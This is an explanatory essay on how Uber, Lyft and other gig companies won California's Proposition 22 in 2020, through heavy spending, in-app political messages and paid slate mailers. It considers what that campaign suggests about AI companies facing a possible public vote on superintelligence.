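# The Uber and Lyft campaign for Proposition 22 as a precedent for AI companies in a vote on superintelligence

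## What Proposition 22 was and how it bears on a vote on superintelligence

Proposition 22 is a law that California voters approved on 3 November 2020. Uber and Lyft, the two largest ride-hailing companies in the United States, put it on the ballot with the delivery company DoorDash, and the delivery companies Instacart and Postmates later joined the campaign. The law let these companies keep treating their drivers as independent contractors, who are self-employed and don't have the minimum wage, overtime and other rights of employees. A year earlier, the state legislature had passed a law meant to end that practice. The companies spent over $200 million and won by almost three million votes. If the public ever voted on superintelligence, could the companies building it win as Uber and Lyft did?

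Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the preamble of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Its one-sentence text, given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in".

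The sentence doesn't specify who the public is, what counts as strong, or how to measure it. A popular vote is one obvious way. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people that would be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. Opinion polls are a third possibility. In the institute's own polling, which thezvi also reported, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Proposition 22 is worth examining closely because companies spent $200 million trying to change voters' minds, which nobody had yet done with the people polled.

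### Whether any such vote is coming

As of early December 2026, no country or US state appears to have scheduled a public vote on superintelligence. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so any vote there would have to be held state by state. California is a likely place for one because its citizens can write laws themselves and several leading AI companies are based there.

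Five initiatives to regulate AI were proposed in California, but none is among the fourteen statewide measures that the California Secretary of State lists for November 2026. *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), from the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, describes them: two rival measures on chatbots and children, one on research charities that turn themselves into for-profit companies, and two that would set up state commissions to oversee AI companies. None of the five would have prohibited superintelligence. The closest was Alexander Oldham's proposal for an AI Safety Commission, which could have licensed AI companies and refused them permission to expand what their systems can do. The state cleared it for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative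 (2026)*, but it did not reach the ballot.

Some Americans have voted on data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limiting data centre development in 40 of 41 local contests, and that five of the measures they approved were complete bans. These results show that the industry can lose at the ballot box. They are much weaker evidence about a vote on superintelligence, because a data centre is a building near the voters that takes up land and uses water.

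Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently would go through Congress, not to a public vote (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, published in September). In Switzerland, citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Campaigners there launched an initiative in March 2026 that would place duties on providers of AI systems that generate content. Judging by Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights*, its subject is people's rights online.

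A hypothetical California vote on superintelligence might restrict AI companies less than a defeat in 2020 would have restricted Uber. An AI company can train a model in another state, whereas Uber has to operate in San Francisco to serve passengers there.

### From the Dynamex ruling to the ballot

The dispute over drivers started with Dynamex, a courier company that converted its delivery drivers from employees into contractors in 2004. Drivers sued. In April 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* that, under the state's rules on wages and hours, a worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove all three of these conditions: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work, the work is outside the company's usual business, and the worker has an established trade or business of the same kind.

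The second condition was the difficult one for Uber, because it is hard to argue that driving passengers is outside the usual business of a company that people use for rides. Uber did argue this, saying that it supplies technology and the drivers supply the rides.

Assembly Bill 5, or AB 5, wrote the court's test into statute in 2019 and extended it to other parts of employment law, such as unemployment insurance. The legislature exempted a number of occupations, but not app-based drivers. On 30 August 2019, while the bill was still before the legislature, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each put $30 million into campaign accounts, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. The companies first used the prospect of an initiative as a bargaining threat. A Lyft spokesperson said at the time that the company still hoped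 for a deal and was confident about going to the voters if it did not get one.

Despite the threat, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 5 on 18 September without the exemption. Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, replied that the company would not automatically reclassify its drivers and would fight claims in arbitration and in court. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, said that Lyft was "focused on operating as we are". On 29 October the companies' campaign filed its initiative.

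### How a California initiative works

An initiative is a proposed law that goes to a popular vote if its backers gather enough signatures. The backers write the text themselves and send it to the state's attorney general, who gives it an official title and summary. The backers then have 180 days to collect signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions*. An ordinary statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to 546,651 for the 2026 ballot. County officials verify the signatures. Under the rules that the California Secretary of State publishes, a measure is eligible if the count of valid signatures is above 110% of the requirement, and it qualifies 131 days before the election unless its backers withdraw it first. A company that can afford to collect the signatures can therefore offer to withdraw the measure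 in exchange for a bill it likes better.

An initiative statute passes with a simple majority of votes. The legislature cannot then amend it without voter approval unless the initiative itself allows it. Proposition 22 allowed amendments only by a seven-eighths vote of each chamber.

Anyone can use this procedure in principle, but in 2024 the average initiative campaign in California cost nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia. An AI company could easily afford that. The backers of the 2025 initiative on research charities, who included the mother of a former OpenAI employee, had to post an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other very rich people for support.

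The backers of a ballot measure do not control its title. For Proposition 22 the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, chose "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits to Certain Drivers". The Yes campaign called the title slanted and went to court to change it, but lost. The companies still won the vote with that title on the ballot.

### The lawsuit and the threat to shut down

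In May 2020 Becerra and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco also sued Uber and Lyft for disregarding AB 5. On 10 August a San Francisco judge found that the two companies were misclassifying their drivers and ordered them to stop while the case continued. The order was to take effect after ten days.

Both companies said they might suspend their apps in California unless a court postponed the order. Lyft announced that its rides in the state would end just before midnight on 20 August. Hours before that deadline, the Court of Appeal put the order on hold, on the condition that the chief executives swear they had plans ready to comply with AB 5 if the companies lost the appeal and Proposition 22 failed. The apps kept running, so it is not known whether the companies would have carried out the threat.

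On 22 October, twelve days before the election, the Court of Appeal upheld the August order. Uber and Lyft would have 30 days to make the changes, unless voters approved Proposition 22.

By the autumn of 2020, Californians who used Uber had good reason to think that the service might disappear, or shrink and cost more, if the measure failed. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was saying that if drivers became employees, Uber would operate in far fewer cities, charge more for rides and have full-time jobs for only a small fraction of its drivers. An AI company facing a vote on superintelligence would find it harder to give a similar warning, because a ban on a future system would not, on its face, switch off the chatbot people already use. The company could still argue that a ban would deprive its current product of investment, or it could threaten to leave the state, but voters would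 have to believe in a longer chain of events than an immediate shutdown. A measure drafted broadly enough to cover current models would bring back the threat of an immediate shutdown.

### What a Yes and a No each did

A Yes vote made app-based drivers independent contractors by statute and gave them a separate, smaller set of benefits. A No vote left AB 5 in force for the courts to apply, but did not itself make anyone an employee. According to the official quick guide, the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020), the companies would then have to hire drivers as employees "if the courts say" that AB 5 required it. After 22 October, the courts seemed fairly unlikely to say otherwise.

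Drivers' main gain was a guaranteed minimum for their earnings. If a driver's pay, excluding tips, came to less than 120% of the minimum wage for "engaged time" plus 30 cents per engaged mile, the company had to make up the difference. Engaged time runs from when the driver accepts a request to when the trip or delivery ends, so it excludes time spent waiting for the next request.

That definition makes a large difference to drivers' minimum pay. Suppose a driver logs in for 40 hours in a week and is engaged for 25 of them. California's minimum wage for large employers in 2021 was $14 an hour, so the floor was $16.80 an hour for 25 hours, or $420 before the mileage payment. An employee with the same 40 hours would have to receive at least $560, if waiting counts as work. The two amounts are equal only when the driver is engaged for five-sixths of the time. Drivers could and did earn more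 than the minimum, but how much more also depends on what is counted. A University of California, Riverside study that the companies paid for put drivers' earnings after the vote at $34.46 an hour, including tips but without counting waiting time or deducting the cost of running a car. The drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United, which opposed the measure, backed a study of 21 drivers that put earnings at $6.20 an hour, after subtracting vehicle expenses and the value of the benefits an employee would have had.

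The health benefit also depended on engaged hours. Drivers who averaged at least 25 a week over a quarter got a stipend worth 82% of the average premium on the state's insurance exchange, those who averaged between 15 and 25 got 41%, and those below 15 got nothing. The companies also had to provide accident insurance covering at least $1 million in medical costs and lost income, with disability payments of 66% of a driver's average earnings for up to two years. Other clauses required background checks and safety training, and barred drivers from working more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break.

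In exchange, drivers gave up any claim to be employees under state law, and so lost the ordinary minimum wage, overtime, paid sick leave, unemployment insurance and state workers' compensation. They kept control of their hours. A company would lose the right to treat drivers as contractors under the measure if it set their hours, required them to accept particular jobs or barred them from working for a competitor.

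Most voters were deciding on other people's working conditions, not their own pay, and on a service they might use, which a Yes vote would keep as it was. A vote on superintelligence could put the AI companies on either side. If campaigners proposed a prohibition, the companies would campaign for a No vote, but like Uber and Lyft in 2020 they could argue for leaving things as they were. If a prohibition were already law, as the Statement's signatories want, the companies couldn't make that argument and would need a Yes vote for something nobody had yet used.

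### The result

The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020) records a certified count of 9,958,425 Yes votes to 7,027,820 No votes on Proposition 22, or 58.6% to 41.4%. Turnout was high, at about 81% of registered voters, and more than 95% of those who cast a ballot voted on the measure. Voters rejected seven of the twelve statewide measures that day, and Proposition 22 narrowly had the highest Yes share of the twelve.

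People on both sides immediately saw Proposition 22 as a precedent. Lyft's chief policy officer, Anthony Foxx, called it "a model that can be replicated and can be scaled" in a statement that Ballotpedia collected. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry then at New York University, and the law professor Veena Dubal called the campaign a "political template" for corporations that want to write their own laws.

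## How the Yes campaign spent its money and used the apps

### Who paid

The committees for Proposition 22 raised $205.4 million, by Ballotpedia's final count, and the committees against it raised $18.9 million. That is eleven times as much money for the Yes side. It comes to a little over $20 for every Yes vote, and less than $3 for every No vote. Five companies supplied practically all of the Yes money:

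| Company | Cash ($ million) | In kind ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 51.25 | 8.28 | 59.53 |
| DoorDash | 51.25 | 0.82 | 52.07 |
| Lyft | 47.50 | 1.46 | 48.96 |
| Instacart | 31.25 | 0.35 | 31.60 |
| Postmates | 11.50 | 1.83 | 13.33 |

An in-kind contribution is a gift of goods, services or staff time, which the donor reports at its estimated value. The companies' messages through their own apps count as in-kind contributions.

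Labour unions paid for the No campaign. The largest donor, the Service Employees International Union, gave about $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California’s ballot measure battles* (2020). That is less than a tenth of what Uber gave.

Other published totals differ, mostly because money was still arriving when they were reported. The California Secretary of State (2020) counted $188.9 million for the measure and $15.9 million against it up to 14 October. Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors*, from election week, gives $202.9 million and $19.7 million. Some outlets also added the two sides together. Manthey (2020), in *Prop. 22*, reported on election day that the measure had attracted more than $204 million, almost exactly the sum of both sides' contributions up to 14 October. By coincidence,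 the Yes side alone had also spent $204 million by the end. An organiser with Rideshare Drivers United told Capital & Main (2020), in *Uber and Lyft’s Proposition 22 Spent Big, Won Big*, that the companies had outspent their opponents by 20 to 1, but on any of these counts the ratio was between 10 and 12 to 1.

Proposition 22 was the most expensive ballot measure in California's history at the time. Two sports betting measures broke the record in 2022, at a combined cost of $463 million, and voters rejected both.

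### What the money bought

The Yes campaign seems to have spent much of its money on television. It ran video testimonials from drivers who said they would lose flexible work if the measure failed. Roger Salazar, a Democratic strategist, said Californians were seeing the ads "basically nonstop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, Lyft push Prop. 22 message where you can’t escape it*. Critics replied that no employment law stopped the companies from letting employees choose their hours.

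The campaign spent far less on online advertising. By early October it had spent $1.9 million on 238 Google ads and more than $4 million on Facebook, $890,000 of it in a single week. The combined amount was about 3% of what the campaign had raised.

The campaign also gave $2 million to the California Republican Party and spent millions on consultants, lobbyists and public relations firms, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. KQED reported that some of these firms personally attacked academics who criticised the companies, including the law professor Veena Dubal. Dubal also said that Twitter users had posted her home address and salary, according to Capital & Main, which did not connect those accounts to the campaign.

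The Yes campaign spent some of its money on digital ads in newspapers. By mid-September the San Francisco Chronicle had received a little over $36,000 and the San Diego Union-Tribune $13,500. Both papers endorsed the measure without mentioning the payments. This is weak evidence that the ads bought the endorsements, because the Sacramento Bee received almost $48,000, more than either paper, and told its readers to vote No.

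### Messages to customers

The campaign stood out for its use of the companies' own apps. In early October 2020, Uber used a pop-up to warn Californians ordering a ride that if Proposition 22 failed, waiting times and prices would go up and drivers would lose their livelihoods. Customers had to tap a button marked "confirm" before they could continue with their order.

Some customers took this as a demand for their agreement. One complained on Twitter of having to confirm that "my politics are acceptable to the megacorporation" before using the service. Uber replied that it had never meant to make anyone express support, and that this was the button everyone taps to confirm a ride. It changed the wording to "continue to ride". Uber's explanation is believable, since apps often reuse buttons. After the change, customers no longer seemed to be endorsing anything, but they still had to get past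 the message before they could get a car.

Uber also sent push notifications, which appear on a phone's screen even when the app is closed. One, sent the week 21 million ballots were being mailed to voters, read: "Vote early on Prop. 22. Support drivers and help keep Uber in your city." The last words recalled the companies' threat in August to suspend their services. Another alert advertised the endorsement of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose president argued that fewer rides would mean more drunk drivers on the road. Inside the app, a small bubble reading "Yes on 22" came out of the car icon.

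Uber did not target these alerts very precisely. The Markup's *Gig-Worker-Based Tech Companies Are Throwing Everything at a California Election* (2020) reports that a man received one in Dublin, Ireland, though he had last been in California in December 2018. The story probably reached a reporter because he was a colleague of some of the measure's opponents.

The other companies were less insistent. Lyft asked for a Yes vote in its app, and Postmates sent its customers notifications. CalMatters (2020) reported that Instacart emailed its customers as "The Instacart Team", inviting them to learn how the measure "supports the best possible shopper experience in California". Instacart's "shoppers" are the workers who pick out and deliver the groceries. Uber and Lyft had sent their own emails in August, just after a judge ordered them to treat drivers as employees.

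The Yes campaign itself also sent text messages to Californians. Its spokesperson, Geoff Vetter, said the campaign got its contacts from public data, such as the voter file, or from people who had signed up to learn more.

### Messages to drivers and office staff

In September, Uber's app began showing pop-ups headed "Prop. 22 is progress" to Hector Castellanos, a full-time driver who opposed the measure. He had to tap either "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK" to continue, and he told KQED that the pop-ups came back repeatedly through the day. Uber's spokesperson, Davis White, said that this was not the normal experience. He said drivers should see the pop-up once, when signing off, and that Uber had since changed it so that they could close it without answering. Uber also showed riders pop-ups saying that their drivers supported Proposition 22, which was untrue of Castellanos, and encouraging them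 to ask their drivers about it.

Uber used other messages in the driver app to promote the measure's benefits, such as 120% of the minimum wage and at least $300 a month towards health insurance. The 120% applied only to engaged time, so it was worth less than it may have sounded. Postmates and Lyft put their messages in a "newsroom" section of their driver apps, which one Postmates driver described as easy to ignore. Several drivers who sent screenshots to The Markup asked it not to name them because they feared losing their work.

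According to a lawsuit that drivers filed in October, Uber also asked them to record videos in support of the measure and to answer surveys about how they would vote. These requests matter for judging one of the Yes campaign's main claims, made in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, that drivers supported independence "by 4:1 margin". In the campaign's advertising, that figure came from an informal poll on The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, and nothing ensured that the respondents were drivers. The blog's owner, Harry Campbell, said the result matched what drivers were telling him. Vetter said the poll was more accurate because nobody had paid the respondents.

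KQED found problems in other surveys too. Edelman, a public relations firm, had respondents read a passage from a favourable news article before giving their opinion, and 72% then said they supported the measure. Lyft asked drivers whether "the freedom of being an independent contractor" outweighed the benefits of employment, which implied that employees could have no freedom. The surveys also gave someone who drove three hours a week the same weight as someone who drove fifty, and left out everyone who had quit. Counting each driver once is a reasonable way to find out what most drivers think, but the people who drove most had the most at stake. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College whose team had interviewed hundreds of such workers, said they generally wanted both control over their time and enough money to pay their bills, which a survey cannot record if it makes them choose between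 the two.

Some of the companies had their workers deliver campaign material with customers' orders. DoorDash supplied restaurants with free takeaway bags with Yes on 22 advertising on the sides, which its drivers then carried to customers. The company said restaurants had requested over 4 million bags. Instacart used its app to ask workers at one store in the San Francisco Bay Area to put stickers reading "Yes 22, Save App-Based Jobs and Services" in customers' orders. It said this was optional, and dropped the request after people complained online.

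Uber's office staff got emails, including some from its chief legal officer, Tony West. Kurt Nelson, an Uber software engineer who opposed the measure, said the emails encouraged employees to vote Yes and offered them signs, decals and free T-shirts. Uber declined to comment on the emails.

### What the messages were worth

A company can send political messages to its own customers without paying for advertising space. In 2020 the companies reported such messages to the state as in-kind contributions. On 17 September, for example, Uber contributed a "consumer email list" that it valued at $693,000. It valued its employees' time on the campaign in July and August at $135,000.

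The entry for the email list seems to contradict Vetter's statement to The Markup that no company had given the campaign any customer lists. Uber probably kept the list, sent the emails itself and reported what the use of the list was worth, in which case both can be true.

The Los Angeles Times added up the in-kind contributions through 6 October. Uber had given roughly $3.5 million, Postmates $1.4 million, Lyft $1 million, DoorDash $209,558 and Instacart $122,793. Together they gave about $6.2 million, or about 3% of the $186.2 million the campaign had raised in all.

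In-kind contributions then rose to 6% of the total, or $12.6 million, by Ballotpedia's final count. So about a third of what the campaign raised after early October came in kind, most of it from Uber. The companies may have been using their apps more heavily as voters filled in their ballots, but late reporting would produce the same pattern. The in-kind figures also include staff time and other services as well as messages.

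Even the higher share is a poor measure of what the apps were worth to the campaign, because it is an estimate of what the companies gave, with no market price to check it against. Sean McMorris of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for transparency in politics, told CalMatters that contact details alone are a "goldmine" for a campaign, and that a small nonprofit would have to pay thousands of dollars for such a list. The unions could buy television time, at least in principle, but the screen on which a customer orders a ride was not for sale, so they could not buy a message to Uber's customers as they looked at the price of a ride.

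Before the vote, David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University who studies ballot measures, called the apps "the holy grail of political communication". He was talking about their reach, and reaching people is easier than persuading them. A customer who resents the message may be less likely to vote Yes. Robert Stern, who helped write California's campaign finance law, said he would not be happy to receive such an ad from a company he was doing business with. Mike Roth, a spokesperson for the No campaign, pointed out that corporations usually try hard to keep politics away from their brands. The value that Uber put on its email list does not measure how customers responded to the messages.

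Enlisting customers in a company's campaign was not entirely new. Rob Stutzman, who had worked for Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, said that similar tactics had a long history. The Los Angeles Times cited a 2004 example in which Schwarzenegger teamed up with the retailer Costco to collect signatures for an initiative from shoppers at one of its stores. The 2020 campaign differed mainly in scale, since Uber could reach all its customers in California in one morning and repeat the message the following week.

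An AI company with a popular chatbot could also show users campaign messages there, where its opponents could not buy space. If it reported those messages as the app companies did, they would probably look like a minor part of its campaign in the official figures.

### Why the messages were legal

Campaign finance law required disclosure, and a spokesperson for the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces it, said that political advertising probably complies if it carries a proper notice of who is paying for it. Uber's pop-up carried the words "paid for by Uber" in small grey print. Jerry Goldfeder, an election lawyer, told The Markup that the companies appeared to be complying, since they labelled the messages and reported them to the state. Stern agreed that none of it was illegal.

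California's new consumer privacy law did not prevent the companies from sending the messages either. Catherine Meyer, a lawyer who advises companies on privacy, said that the messages were lawful as long as the companies' privacy statements disclosed this use of customers' data. Uber's policy allowed it to contact users about "elections, ballots, referenda". DoorDash's policy mentioned only promotional offers and other communications "that may be of interest to you", but The Markup judged that even this was probably sufficient. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, objected that a company should not take data it has collected to provide a service and use it for targeted political ads, and he called for a stronger law.

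California's labour code forbids employers to coerce or control their employees' politics, but it does not define where encouragement ends and coercion begins, and it does not cover contractors. Beth Ross, an employment lawyer, knew of no California law that would stop a company from refusing to do business with a contractor who disagreed with its politics. Drivers therefore had the code's protection only if they were employees, and the companies were asking voters to decide whether they were. Uber's office staff were employees, but Ross thought the emails to them were probably legal too, because sending people information is not coercion.

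The state did pursue a few breaches of the disclosure rules. In August opponents complained that Uber and Lyft had broken them with emails inviting customers to "learn more" about the measure. Steven Lucas, the Yes campaign's lawyer, replied that the companies had sent the emails for reasons unconnected with the campaign, but had reported them as contributions anyway "out of an abundance of caution". The commission said that it was investigating. After the election it proposed to fine Lyft, which had put almost $49 million into the campaign. The proposed fine was $3,371, according to Vice's *Lyft Is Getting a Slap on the Wrist*. Business Insider reported that this consisted of $1,499 for emails without a notice that Lyft had paid for them, $936 for robocalls and texts that also lacked one, and $936 for robocalls and texts that bore the wrong name.

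The Fair Political Practices Commission received a similar complaint about social media posts against the measure by the Partnership for Working Families. It closed that case without action (*No Action Closure Letter, FPPC No. 2020-00938*, 2023).

An AI company's political messages would go mostly to customers, whom the labour code does not protect. Under the 2020 rules, the company would have had to label the messages, file a report with the state and include suitable wording in its privacy policy.

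### The drivers' lawsuit

On 22 October 2020 Castellanos and another driver, Benjamin Valdez, sued Uber on behalf of its California drivers. They argued that the messages in the driver app broke the labour code's ban on political coercion. Castellanos told 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, that Uber was warning drivers that only 20 to 30 per cent of them would keep their work if the measure failed. "I feel threatened by this company," he said. The two drivers also argued that Uber would know who had sent in a supportive video and had the power to punish those who had not. White, Uber's spokesperson, called the suit meritless and said the plaintiffs had filed it only for press attention.

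Uber tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court on 27 October, according to Law360's *Valdez et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2020). The drivers asked for a temporary restraining order to stop "coercive" campaigning in the app immediately and, as Courthouse News reported, to require Uber to inform drivers of their voting rights. Judge Richard Ulmer of the San Francisco Superior Court (2020) denied the request on 28 October.

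Ulmer reasoned that the drivers had waited too long, since by their own account the messages had begun in August, and that they had named no driver whom Uber had punished for refusing to cooperate or for speaking against the measure. Those who complained reported little change in their own behaviour. Castellanos, for instance, had tapped "OK" instead of "Yes on Prop 22". Ulmer weighed this against Uber's First Amendment right to free speech. American courts are extremely reluctant to forbid speech in advance, especially political speech, and Ulmer noted that this holds whether or not the speech is true. He thought it would be even worse to make Uber send its drivers a message that they were free to vote No. He also thought the drivers were unlikely to win in the end.

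Ulmer assumed, for the sake of argument, that the drivers were employees, so the gap in the labour code played no part in the ruling. The drivers lost even though this was the assumption most favourable to them.

The reasoning is strongest on delay and free speech, and less convincing on harm. The drivers argued that people who depend on a company for work will do as it asks for fear of what might happen otherwise. If so, a successful threat leaves nobody to punish, and the absence of punished drivers shows very little. But the drivers still needed evidence that many of their colleagues had given in to that fear, and six days before the vote they did not have it.

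The refusal allowed Uber to keep sending the messages until election day. It is unclear how the suit ended. Ulmer's order was a provisional ruling by a trial judge and binds no other court, but his reasoning about free speech does not depend on what Uber sells, so an AI company could make the same argument about political messages in a chatbot.

### Voter guides and endorsements

Opponents objected even more strongly to some of the campaign's mailers. In October voters received cards from "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide", the "Council of Concerned Women Voters Guide" and "Our Voice, Latino Voter Guide", all recommending a Yes vote on Proposition 22. "Feel the Bern" was a slogan of Senator Bernie Sanders's supporters. The Hill's *Democrats accuse tech companies of deceitful tactics* (2020) reported that Sanders opposed the measure, called the mailer a lie and asked Uber and Lyft to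 denounce it. The cards also backed the Democratic presidential ticket of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, who opposed Proposition 22 too, according to The Bold Italic's *With Prop 22, Uber and Lyft Successfully Bought the Vote in California*.

Such cards, known as slate mailers, list recommendations on many candidates and measures under the name of an appealing-sounding group, and campaigns can pay to be included. They go back to at least the 1950s in California, and many exist purely to make money, according to a separate report by CalMatters (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Don’t get ‘Berned’ by sleazy slate mailers* (2020) reported that the Yes campaign paid $20,000 for its place in the "progressive" guide. Axios' *Gig companies face criticism over California campaign tactics* (2020) described the payments as an apparent attempt to associate the measure with progressive causes.

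Public records suggest that the groups were registered businesses that sold space on slate mailers, and that Uber and Lyft did not invent them. The Yes campaign appears to have bought space from them, although KQED reported that public relations firms working for the campaign had created the mailers. Vice's *Uber and Lyft's Shameless Propaganda Is Trying to Steal Protections From Drivers* traced the mailers to Gould and Orellana, a Long Beach firm whose founder, David Gould, was the treasurer of all three groups. The groups seem to have had no members. Buying space from such groups still misleads voters about who supports a measure, and any campaign in California can do it.

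The state took more than three years to deal with the mailers. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Warning Letter Re* (2024) told the three groups that they had broken the law by leaving out part of a required notice and not printing a box around it. The progressive guide had also used a name its group had not registered. The commission imposed no fine because most of the notice was there, it had found no evidence of intent, and the groups had no record of similar violations. It made no finding against the Yes campaign.

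The campaign also presented Proposition 22 as a racial justice measure. Many of its ads featured drivers of colour, and Lyft made a television ad with a recording of Maya Angelou reading a poem. Representative Barbara Lee of Oakland accused the companies of trying to "claim the equity mantle" for a law written in their own interest. Vetter replied that the measure protected the jobs of drivers of colour and would give them guaranteed earnings and help with health care.

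The California branch of the NAACP, one of the country's best-known civil rights organisations, supported the companies. The branch's president, Alice Huffman, wrote articles in favour of the measure. She also owned a consulting firm, AC Public Affairs, which had received $85,000 from the Yes campaign by late October. The final figure was $95,000, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Donated to Community Groups* (2021). That was less than 0.05 per cent of the campaign's budget.

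The payments gave voters less reason to treat the endorsement as an independent judgement, though few voters can have known about them. They do not prove that Huffman would otherwise have opposed the measure. KQED's *California NAACP President Aids Corporate Prop Campaigns* described Huffman's two roles as "unusual — but legal". It found that ballot campaigns endorsed by Huffman or the state NAACP had paid her firm more than $1.2 million that year. Some local NAACP branches campaigned against their state leadership's positions that autumn, and Huffman later resigned, as the East Bay Express' *NAACP Leader Resigns* reported.

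## Three explanations of why the measure passed

People who followed the campaign disagreed about why Proposition 22 passed. Some thought Californians who relied on the apps had voted to keep them. Opponents blamed the companies' money and a message that misled voters about drivers' pay. The Yes campaign said voters had listened to drivers and agreed with them.

If reliance on the apps decided the vote on Proposition 22, a company with a popular chatbot has an advantage that its opponents can't buy. If money and misleading ads decided it, any rich industry could win the same way, with or without an app. If voters already wanted what the measure offered, its passage is poor evidence that companies can win a vote on something most people oppose.

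### Reliance on the apps

The theory behind the first explanation slightly predates the initiative and comes from *Are We All Amazon Primed?* by the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2019). They start from two familiar sources of business power. A company can lobby politicians and give money to their campaigns, or politicians may go easy on it for fear that it will invest elsewhere and take jobs with it. Neither seemed to explain why politicians were so reluctant to regulate the largest technology companies. Google, for example, employs relatively few people, and nobody expects it to stop investing in its own services because of a new rule. Culpepper and Thelen therefore propose a third source, which they call platform power.

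Platform power begins when a company such as Uber or Amazon grows until large numbers of people rely on its service in their daily lives. Consumers depend on Amazon as they once depended on U.S. Steel, but they also like it. They love Lego too, but they don't depend on it. Liking matters because people also depend on their electricity company, yet they want the state to keep it in check.

Customers who rely on a company's service develop what Culpepper and Thelen call tacit allegiance. Most never campaign for the company, but they would resent anyone who made the service worse or took it away. Politicians foresee that resentment and avoid rules that might provoke it, often before the company asks for anything.

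A company can also turn tacit support into active support. When Uber faced unwelcome regulation, it often added a tab to its app that let users send the city government an objection by pressing a button. Few riders care enough about taxi rules to write a letter, but many will press a button. Uber also controlled the message they sent.

Culpepper and Thelen therefore expected platform companies to seek public fights, although most businesses prefer quiet meetings with regulators. In one of their examples, California moved to tax online sales, and Amazon put millions of dollars into a referendum campaign with the slogan "More Jobs Not Taxes". Amazon called off the campaign when legislators agreed to delay the tax for a year. The app companies also threatened a ballot campaign in 2019, but they got no deal.

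The theory also describes when platform power fails. Customers may discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, as Facebook's users did in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over their personal data. Or they may start to respond as citizens rather than consumers, as happened in Denmark after taxi companies drew attention to possible tax evasion by Uber's drivers. The country's largest union paid for a series of comic videos about "Poul Uberman", who praises Uber until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, point out what it is doing to the welfare state. The videos got over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. To test the idea that people respond differently as consumers, Culpepper and Thelen cite an experiment in Japan by Naoi and Kume, in which prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by a modest amount,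 up to 9%.

Drivers' rights may have been a particularly difficult issue for the No campaign. Culpepper and Thelen argue that customers rarely mobilise over harsh working conditions at Amazon because they would have to accept some of the blame, since those conditions make their deliveries fast and cheap. The same would apply to Uber and Lyft passengers, whose rides are cheap because of drivers' conditions.

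Customers can help a company politically only if they vote in the place that makes the rules. Airbnb struggled in New York partly because its guests lived elsewhere. Uber mostly serves local people, so a statewide vote in California suited it well.

The theory in its original form fits the events of 2019 badly, because California's politicians did not defer to Uber. They passed AB 5, and the attorney general later sued. The theory can explain Proposition 22 only if it is extended to include customers defending the company at the ballot box, a backlash that legislators had not feared. This is a natural extension, but it requires customers to vote, whereas politicians may defer to customers who would never have acted.

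Thelen herself extended the theory in this way before the vote, in an interview with Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. She described Proposition 22 as a case of companies "bypassing existing laws through direct appeals to the public". She said such companies can "enlist their users as political allies" against labour and regulators. She thought this worked especially well in the United States because its unions are weak. In other rich countries, consumers are often union members themselves, while American consumers "simply find themselves sucked into a tacit alliance against labor". Her account also leaves some room for money, since she mentioned that investors' funds let these companies absorb years of losses and pay for long legal and political fights.

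The political scientist David McCuan focused more on the apps as a way to reach voters. He told the Los Angeles Times that a popular app was the "ultimate direct marketing" and could change campaign strategy. However, he was speaking a month before the vote, and he described the campaign as a test of what would work, without saying that the messages were winning.

Others put the argument in terms of self-interest. Will Coleman, chief executive of Alto, a smaller ride company, wrote after the vote that once a question goes to voters "it's no longer about drivers. It's about consumers". He added that there are far more consumers than drivers. The drivers' blog The Rideshare Guy reproduced the exchange. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, summed up the companies' pitch as a warning of a return to "the dark ages of having to call a cab".

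Kousser spoke to Bloomberg Government for *Stoking of Pre-Uber 'Dark Ages' Drives California Ballot Message*, which also reported a Redfield and Wilton poll of registered California voters. Roughly a quarter said they used Uber and Lyft at least once a month, and almost a third said they used DoorDash that often. The pollsters thought support for the measure was probably linked to voters' good opinion of the companies.

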